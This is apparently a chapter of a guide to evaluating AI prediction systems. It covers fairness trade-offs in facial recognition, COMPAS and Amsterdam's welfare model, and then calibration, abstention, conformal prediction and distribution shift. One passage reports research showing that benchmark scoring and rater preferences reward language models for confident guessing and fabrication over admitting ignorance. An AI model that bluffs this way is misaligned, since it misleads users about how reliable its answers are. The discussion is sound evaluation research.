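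At strict settings there may be too few errors to compare. In the live-camera test, with a threshold of 55 (the scale differs from Cognitec's) and a watchlist of 180,000 faces, the system raised seven false alerts, all caused by an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The National Physical Laboratory considered it equitable at this setting because the differences were not statistically significant, but with so few alerts that is weak evidence of equality. At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts, none of them for white participants, and at 40 the false positive rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women. The same pattern could easily exist at 55 and go undetected with only seven alerts. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, had found much the same with NEC's live-camera software. There was no significant difference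 at its default threshold, where seven people had false alerts, but significantly more Black people had false alerts at lower thresholds.

False alerts become rarer as the watchlist shrinks, so the laboratory expects a false alert rate of only 0.027% for Black women with a watchlist of 1,800 faces and a threshold of 50. It calls this equitable, even though the difference between groups is statistically significant, because the rate is below the 0.1% limit suggested in police guidance. That is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and someone in the group with the higher rate might disagree.

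A more accurate algorithm can make the choice easier. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the planned replacement for the Cognitec software. Over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every true match and returned no false ones, for any group. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. The test pictures were also generally of good quality, whereas police often have only a still from a security camera.

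### Why error rates cannot all be equal

No system comes close to perfect accuracy at predicting what people will do. When predictions are imperfect and groups have different base rates, the rates of some kinds of error must differ between the groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows this with a short piece of algebra.

Take N people, a share p of whom will have the outcome.

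- The system correctly flags sensitivity × pN people.
- These are a share PPV (the positive predictive value) of everyone it flags, so it wrongly flags [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity × pN.
- There are (1 − p)N people without the outcome. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by this gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × sensitivity

Suppose a system predicts reoffending for two groups of 1,000 defendants, with a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.7 in both.

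| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged. The developers could lower group A's false positive rate to 20% and keep the predictive value at 60%, but sensitivity in that group would then be only 30%. If the system instead had a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the predictive value would be 78% in group A and 60% in group B. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong.

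### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It turns the answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants among those who did not reoffend, and low risk only about half as often among those who did.

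Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Other critics, Flores and colleagues, showed that COMPAS was calibrated for both groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending. (This is similar to equal predictive value but doesn't guarantee it, because one group may have more of the very high scores above the threshold.)

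ProPublica compared COMPAS ratings among defendants grouped by whether they later reoffended, while Northpointe compared reoffending rates among defendants grouped by rating. Chouldechova reanalysed the data, on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and found that both descriptions were accurate. In this sample, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. If predictive value and sensitivity were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The rest of ProPublica's gap comes from the higher sensitivity of COMPAS for Black defendants, meaning that it wrongly rated a smaller share of Black reoffenders as low-risk.

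Some critics objected that ProPublica counted any score above 4 as high risk, and proposed 7 instead. Chouldechova found that a significant gap remained at 7. The base rates are open to more serious doubt, because "reoffended" here means that the police arrested the person again. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from errors in the labels.

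*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) compared COMPAS with human judgement. Dressel and Farid gave each of 400 online workers 50 short descriptions of defendants and asked who would reoffend. The workers were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, and their predictions also showed marked racial disparities. Chouldechova's identity applies to human predictions too, so if they are equally reliable for two groups with different base rates, their error rates will differ between the groups.

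Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. But they thought the original design had made the task unusually easy, because it gave participants only five facts about each defendant and told them after every answer whether they were right, and because almost half of the defendants did reoffend. When they asked about violent crime, which had a base rate of 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

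Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have scored 89%, so a better test is how well people and tools rank defendants by risk. In one dataset with fuller descriptions, 58% of those who reoffended were in the half of defendants whom people considered riskiest, while 74% were in the half that another tool, the LSI-R, ranked riskiest. These results are good evidence that such tools can be more accurate than lay people, but they don't address the racial gap in errors.

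### Whether equal error rates are the right goal

One objection to ProPublica's measure is that a gap in false positive rates need not mean the system has treated anyone unfairly. Suppose police bring in 300 more people from group A for trivial matters, none of whom will reoffend, and the system correctly flags none of them. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 46.7% to 29%, although nothing would have changed for the original defendants.

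Equalizing the rates can also have unwelcome effects. If developers use a different threshold for each group, two people with the same risk may get different ratings because of their race. Developers could also close the gap simply by making more mistakes about the group that had the lower error rate. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) describes trade-offs of this sort, both between kinds of fairness and between fairness and accuracy.

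The case for equal error rates depends on what happens to the people the system misclassifies. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence. If it adds a year, defendants in group A who would never have reoffended serve an average of 3.2 months more than their counterparts in group B, even though high-risk ratings are equally reliable in the two groups. Her argument applies where a high-risk rating brings a penalty. If it brings drug treatment or help finding work, a wrong high-risk rating does less damage and missed cases matter more.

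The objection is most persuasive when the base rates really differ and the evaluator has measured them well. It has little force against the false matches in the police tests, because no participant in those searches was in the database and the testers had balanced the custody images by group. It also doesn't excuse the hospital that never gave one group a blood test. Even someone who doesn't want error rates to be equal has reason to measure them, because developers may be able to remove the cause of a gap.

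### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a welfare model called Smart Check and explicitly aimed to make it fair. The model used 15 inputs to score applications, and the scores determined which ones needed investigation. None of the inputs recorded gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could act as proxies for these. Flagged applications weren't automatically rejected, but investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

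Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the city's code and documents. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. For the original model, these show:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
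| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants when measured by the share of its flags that were wrong, but against non-Dutch applicants on the other three measures. The figures imply base rates, as judged by caseworkers, of about 47% for Dutch applications and 60% for non-Dutch ones. Because these rates differ, Chouldechova's identity rules out equality on all the measures at once.

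The city decided to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. But if the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant with a correct application. The gap arises because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications were correct.

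In a trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, experts re-examined those the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

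The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to applications from people with a Western nationality that had deserved investigation and to applications from people with a non-Western nationality that had not, and less weight to the rest. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In its public register entry, the City of Amsterdam stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

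However, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the disadvantage of full-time parents. Bias can fall by two definitions at once, although Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing it by one always increases it by another. A perfect model would have no wrong flags in either group, and it would flag 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants, a smaller difference than the original model's 35% and 53%. But reweighting the same records gives the model no new information to bring it closer to a perfect one.

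From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and the bias changed direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly rose, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem hardly changed. In November the city shelved the project.

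Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags, but the low one doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, since dividing three months of applications into groups could leave small numbers to compare. The city also couldn't tell whether caseworkers would have done better in those months, because the model had completely replaced their screening.

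## Measuring whether stated probabilities can be trusted

Amsterdam's welfare model flagged too many people partly because its threshold was too low. A standard method for choosing a threshold requires the model to be calibrated, so that a score of 10% corresponds to a risk of about 10%.

Suppose the hospital decides that missing a case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Count a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9. For a patient whose true risk is p, staying silent has an expected cost of 9p. Sounding the alert has an expected cost of 1 − p, because the alert is wasted only if the patient is well. The alert is cheaper whenever 9p exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In general,

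threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The formula can also show how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify a given threshold. The 15% threshold in the original sepsis example is justified only if a miss is about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and someone should ask the committee that chose it whether they believe that.

If a patient has a score of 8% but a true risk of 16%, the system sends no alert. The expected loss is 9 × 0.16 = 1.44, compared with 0.84 for an alert. If the true risk had been 8%, sending no alert would have been right (0.72 against 0.92). The hospital set the correct threshold, but the decision was wrong because the score was half the true risk.

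A system does not need calibration if only the order of its scores is used, as when a programme offers 300 places to the 300 people with the highest scores. Calibration matters when someone relies on the value of a score, for example to weigh a risk against the consequences of acting, or to decide that a patient with an "8%" risk can be left while the clinician sees another.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

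Suppose the hospital looks up what happened to 1,000 patients. To keep the arithmetic short, this model produces only four different scores.

| Score | Patients | Had sepsis | Observed rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0 |
| 8% | 300 | 48 | 16% | 8 |
| 30% | 150 | 30 | 20% | 10 |
| 70% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 20 |

A reliability diagram plots these scores along the bottom and the observed rates up the side. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 8% lies above the diagonal because the model understates the risk, and the points for 30% and 70% lie below it.

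Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each gap by its share of the patients:

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.049

The scores are off by 4.9 points on average. Real models produce thousands of different scores, so evaluators sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each bin's average score with its observed rate.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's score and the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for none), and calculating it requires no bins. Of the 300 patients with a score of 8%, the 48 with sepsis contribute (0.08 − 1)² = 0.8464 each and the other 252 contribute 0.08² = 0.0064 each. Lower Brier scores are better, and the Brier score for all 1,000 patients is 0.092.

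For patients who share a score s and an observed rate r, the average squared difference between score and outcome equals (s − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures the uncertainty that remains even when s equals r, and it makes up most of the total here (0.087 of 0.092). Because the first term is smallest when s equals r, forecasters can't expect to improve their result by reporting anything except the probability they believe. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

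Neither number depends on the threshold. The patients with scores of 30% and 70% contribute half of the ECE, yet the hospital would rightly alert for all of them. Only the error at 8% leads to wrong decisions. Correcting that score would cut the total loss for the 1,000 patients from 667 to 487, so an evaluator who knows the threshold should first check the scores near it.

### How miscalibration goes unnoticed

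The crudest check compares the average score with the base rate. In the table these are 11.4% and 11.3%. The model appears well calibrated on this check because its underestimates of risk for some patients cancel out its overestimates for others.

Wide bins cause the same problem. With two bins, split at 50%, the ECE of the same scores falls from 0.049 to 0.019. Ten equal-width bins, a common choice, leave the ECE at 0.049 but group the scores of 2% and 8% together. The diagram then shows 800 patients with an average score of 4.25% and an observed rate of 7.25%. Both figures are under the 10% threshold, so the diagram doesn't show that 300 of these patients should have had an alert.

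Pooling different kinds of patient can hide an error at any bin width. Suppose 500 younger and 500 older patients all have a score of 12%, and 20 of the younger and 100 of the older patients have sepsis. The observed rate is also 12%, but the risk is 4% for the younger patients, who each get a needless alert, and 20% for the older patients.

When tested on few cases, a perfectly calibrated model will appear miscalibrated, and real miscalibration can go unnoticed. In a bin of 20 patients whose true risk and score are both 10%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 5 points between the score and the observed rate. ECE adds up gaps regardless of sign, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. But if 20 patients have a score of 8% and a true risk of 16%, there is a 36% chance that two or fewer will turn out to be ill, and the evaluator will then see nothing wrong.

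A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that stating one's overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer gives an ECE of zero, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the hospital, all 1,000 patients would get a score of 11.3%, and the system would alert for everyone, at a cost of 887. The Brier score detects this problem, since it is worse for the constant score (0.100) than for the miscalibrated model (0.092), which at least separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. An evaluator should therefore report ECE together with a measure of how well the scores rank cases.

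These checks all assume that the labels accurately measure the outcome of interest. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but its scores were a badly inaccurate measure of how ill they were.

### Where overconfidence comes from

A model is overconfident when the probabilities it gives its answers are higher than the share of those answers that are right. One cause is overfitting, in which the model learns chance patterns in its training records. Suppose all four patients in those records with some rare combination of readings had sepsis. A flexible model may give the next such patient a score near 100%. But if the true risk is 60%, all four would have sepsis by chance 13% of the time. A hospital's records contain many rare combinations, so this is likely to happen for some of them.

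The training objective can make miscalibration worse. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. So once a large network classifies nearly all its training records correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by pushing the network's probabilities towards 0 and 100%. The network won't be right as often on new cases as those probabilities imply.

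This likely explains a result reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017). As neural networks became more accurate at classification, their stated probabilities became less reliable. The paper traced the effect to greater model capacity and to changes in normalization and regularization (techniques that stabilize training and limit overfitting), but did not explain why these harmed calibration while improving accuracy.

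*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first stage of training a large language model, in which it learns to predict text, tends to produce a calibrated model. If scaling the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training hasn't finished, so a model that has reached a minimum should not have this kind of miscalibration. The paper also presents OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after reinforcement learning.

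Calibration at this stage doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of later training and testing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model for such tests reward bluffing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

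Their remedy applies the threshold formula to test scoring. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 90% the penalty is 9 points. Answering with a probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%. Three of the four writers worked at OpenAI, which competes on these leaderboards. The incentive to guess follows from the current scoring, but the paper doesn't measure how much of any model's overconfidence it causes.

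Human raters probably contribute as well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how people comparing a model's answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a reward model trained on their choices gives confident fabrications higher scores than admissions of ignorance.

A further problem arises when a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, because the chatbot writes "90%" in the same way as it writes everything else. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different type of model, attributes the problem to the training text. The model has learned from it how people express confidence, but not how often it is right when it does so itself. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models contain a well-calibrated signal of whether their answer is correct, and that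 this signal is almost unrelated to the one that governs their stated confidence. Adjusting the output to match the first signal substantially reduced calibration error. The training text therefore can't be the whole explanation, because at least some of the information exists inside the model but isn't reflected in the probability it states.

### What language models state and how often they are right

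In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests and on spotting false answers but, apart from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, consistently underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

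The LifeEval test avoids the problems of binning and small samples because the true probabilities are known. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities come from American life tables. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the 1-year margin, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, when the true figure was 92.0%.

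Models that reason at length before answering had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average probability of 53.4% and scored 53.8%, while Claude Haiku 3 stated an average of 79.8% and scored 53.0%. The weaker models also gave 91% of their probabilities as multiples of 5, which limits how finely they could distinguish levels of risk.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 newer models, three times each. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer answered the same questions. The "constant" column is an addition to their results. It gives the Brier score of someone equally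 accurate who states that accuracy as the confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier | Constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
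| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which scores 0.1875. That sounds more damning than it is. Someone who is right 69% of the time and truthfully says 69% each time scores 0.212, also worse than the random guesser, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to forecast than one with a 69% chance. The constant column is a fairer comparison. By that standard Claude Opus 4.6 has a good sense of which answers are wrong, the stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro is worth no more than a constant, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is much worse than a constant.

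The researchers also conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The evidence is weak, because Gemini ties with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score to three decimal places and the difference in ECE is within the variation between runs. Flash-Lite is better evidence that calibration doesn't always improve with each release, as it was much worse calibrated than Google's older models.

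Results can be far worse for small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, was right 15.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.783. The probabilities the model computed internally for its answers were better, but still poor, with an ECE of 0.497. By contrast, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than internal probabilities for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They warn that their comparison is skewed, because once a model has written its reasoning and named an answer, the internal probability of repeating that answer is bound to be high. Evaluators should test both stated and internal probabilities when they have access to both.

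The most alarming figures come from a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported calibration errors above 80% at launch, when models answered under 10% of the questions correctly. (It squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the root, which gives large gaps more weight. The hospital's scores would have an error of 7.4 points by this method instead of 4.9.) Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* credits Scale AI with newer results from May 2026:

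| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |

Calibration error has fallen, but higher accuracy alone could explain much of the fall. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 80 points when it is right 10% of the time and 44 points when it is right 46% of the time. The questions are also a biased sample, because contributors could submit a question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. This favours questions on which models are confidently wrong, so the figures are a poor guide to how overconfident a model will be on routine insurance claims.

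Calibration also varies with the task for systems that don't write text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer, on choosing the better of two responses. On one set of questions, their ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst, Solar Decide, was 90% sure on average but right in 67% of cases. On a second set, where the better response was more obvious, its ECE was 0.03. The researchers suspect that some responses labelled "worse" in the first set were just as good, which may explain part of the gap between confidence and accuracy there. (They also found that good calibration did not protect these models against bias.) A vendor's claim that a model is calibrated means little unless it specifies the cases on which the model was tested.

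### People are overconfident too

Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Vanity may contribute, but the effect can also arise because confidence is only a rough guess at accuracy. Suppose someone's accuracy drops from 95% on an easy test to 50% on a hard one, while their confidence drops only from 88% to 70%. They will be 7 points underconfident on the easy test and 20 points overconfident on the hard one. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation for people and think it also applies to language models, whose LifeEval results show the same pattern.

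If that is right, a figure for how overconfident a person or a model is depends heavily on how hard the test was. Comparing a doctor's figure from one study with a model's from another is therefore close to meaningless unless both answered the same questions.

ConfidenceBench compares models with one volunteer, who had the lowest ECE of anyone and a Brier score close to the best models'. The volunteer had internet access and a minute per question, and gave only 200 answers, which leaves few in each bin. The result suggests that an attentive person's stated probabilities can indicate which of their answers are wrong as well as the best of these models' do. It doesn't show whether a ward doctor or a loan officer is better calibrated than the system they use. To test that, professionals and systems would have to state probabilities for the same real cases.

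People can become better calibrated by answering a long series of trivia questions, stating a probability for each answer, and then seeing how often they were right at each probability level. Asking them what information they might be missing also helps. Michael and colleagues see a parallel in the better calibration of reasoning models, though they didn't test whether the reasoning caused it.

### Recalibrating the scores

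The simplest correction is to replace each score with the rate observed at that score. The hospital would turn 8% into 16%, 30% into 20% and 70% into 50%. It should calculate these rates from patients the developers kept out of training, then check them on a different set of patients, since a correction can overfit too.

When developers have few cases to learn from, they often prefer a correction with only one adjustable number. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes one such correction, temperature scaling, in which developers divide the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. They choose T using held-out data. For a yes-or-no prediction, the raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so setting T to 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.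 Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective, and often better than more complicated methods.

Temperature scaling never changes which answer has the highest probability, so it does not change classification accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. It can change decisions that depend on a threshold other than 50%, which is the reason to use it for a sepsis alert.

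But temperature scaling can only move all the scores towards 50% or all of them away from it. The hospital's 8% should rise towards 50% and its 30% should fall away from it, so no single value of T can correct both. With T = 2, the 8% would become 23%, which is an improvement, but the 2% would become 12.5%, and the hospital would start sounding alerts for 500 patients whose scores were already accurate.

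This kind of recalibration cannot separate patients with the same score. The younger and older patients who shared a score of 12% would both stay at 12% unless the hospital fitted a separate correction for each age group.

### Declining to answer

A system can also pass doubtful cases to a person, which is worthwhile when referral has a lower expected loss than either an alert or silence. Suppose a specialist can settle any case correctly, and each referral counts as a loss of 0.4 on the hospital's scale. For a patient with risk p, the expected loss is 9p from silence and 1 − p from an alert. Both are above 0.4 when the risk is between 4.4% and 60%, so the hospital should refer every patient in that range.

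Abstention gives some protection against miscalibration. The patient with a score of 8% and a true risk of 16% goes to the specialist either way, at a cost of 0.4 instead of 1.44. The drawback is the specialist's workload, since 450 of the 1,000 patients fall in this range. The specialist will also make mistakes, so the real benefit will be smaller. Abstention doesn't help with confident errors, because an ill patient to whom the model gives a score of 2% won't be referred.

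Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how well language models abstain on factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct, which also include refusals and partial answers. Its net score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

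Whether Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 9 points higher. With Kalai and colleagues' 9-point penalty, it would score about −130 per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about +18. The hallucination rate alone isn't enough to rank models either, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

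### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers in place of a single one and guarantees how often the list will contain the truth. To get lists that are right 90% of the time, the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom the developers kept out of training.
2. For each one, note the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
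3. Sort these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 90th. Say it is 0.15.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient 50% for sepsis, 30% for a viral infection, 12% for dehydration and 8% for a drug reaction, the list is "sepsis or viral infection".

To prove this, we rank the probability for the new patient's correct diagnosis together with the other 99. If the new patient comes from the same pool, that probability is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. Whenever it is, the list contains the correct diagnosis. The proof doesn't require the model to be calibrated or accurate. However, a bad model produces longer lists, and a list of every possible diagnosis is useless even though it contains the correct one.

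The guarantee holds only on average across patients, so at the original base rate of 5%, even an alert that never sounds would meet a 95% guarantee. The hospital can get a guarantee for each group by running the procedure separately for patients with and without sepsis, or for each age group, if it has enough past patients in each.

The proof also depends on the new patient coming from the same pool as the past ones. This assumption is called exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probabilities. Suppose the lists contain the right diagnosis for 96% of adults and 36% of children. While children make up a tenth of the patients, the overall figure is 90%, the guaranteed rate. If the hospital opens a children's ward and their share rises to half, the overall figure drops to 66%, although neither the model nor the procedure has changed.

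Recalibration has the same weakness, because a correction that turns 8% into 16% is based on the patients the hospital used to calculate it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift. A hospital that has recalibrated its alert still needs to find out when its patients have changed.

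## Testing and monitoring for distribution shift

A change in the patients can also invalidate every other error rate an evaluator has measured. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* gives the usual formal definition. A shift occurs when the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability that a case has inputs x and label y, differs between the training data and the data the model receives later.

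The joint distribution can be split into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the inputs, and P(x | y) describes what patients with a given label look like. Researchers name three types of shift according to which factor changes:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. The hospital treats more cancer patients, but a patient with a given chart is as likely to have sepsis as before.
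- Label shift: P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't. Sepsis becomes rarer, but the patients who have it look the same.
- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes. The same chart now means a different risk.

### What each type does to an alert

Covariate shift can change the overall error rates even if the system handles each kind of patient as before, just as the new children's ward lowered the success rate of the conformal lists. The error rates of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into Epic Systems' medical records software, depend on which patients a hospital treats. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas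 and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version at three hospitals around Boston. This version flagged 67% of the sepsis patients over 69 but only 35% of those under 34. It also flagged 32% of the over-69s who didn't have sepsis, compared with less than 1% of the under-34s who didn't. If a hospital's patients get older, both rates will probably rise.

Label shift mainly affects how much staff can trust an alert. Suppose sepsis in the original example falls from 5% of patients to 2%, while sensitivity stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%. The alert now flags 160 of the 200 patients with sepsis and 980 of the 9,800 others. Its positive predictive value drops from 29.6% to 160/1,140, or 14.0%, so nurses get about six false alarms for every correct alert.

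The scores become wrong as well. When only the base rate changes, Bayes' theorem multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by the same factor:

(0.02/0.98) / (0.05/0.95) = 0.39

A score of 22%, which used to be accurate, now corresponds to a risk of 9.9%, and a score at the 15% threshold corresponds to a risk of 6.4%. To keep alerting at a true risk of 15%, the hospital would have to raise the threshold on the old scores to about 31%.

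This correction assumes that patients with and without sepsis look the same as before, which may not be true. In the Boston data, 0.7% of the under-34s had sepsis, compared with 7.0% of the over-69s. Yet the positive predictive value was higher for the younger group (22.9% against 13.7%), because the model raised few false alarms about them. The younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, so its figure is imprecise, but an evaluator can't work out predictive value from the base rate alone.

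Concept shift is harder to correct, because the hospital needs new diagnoses to learn how the data in a patient's chart now relate to disease. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new treatment guidelines that alter how the predictors relate to outcomes. It classes new laboratory instruments as a change in the inputs, but a single event can cause both types of shift. If new thermometers read half a degree too high, the recorded temperatures change, and so does their relation to diagnoses, because a reading of 38.5°C now means the patient's temperature is 38.0°C.

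### Cues that work only in the training data

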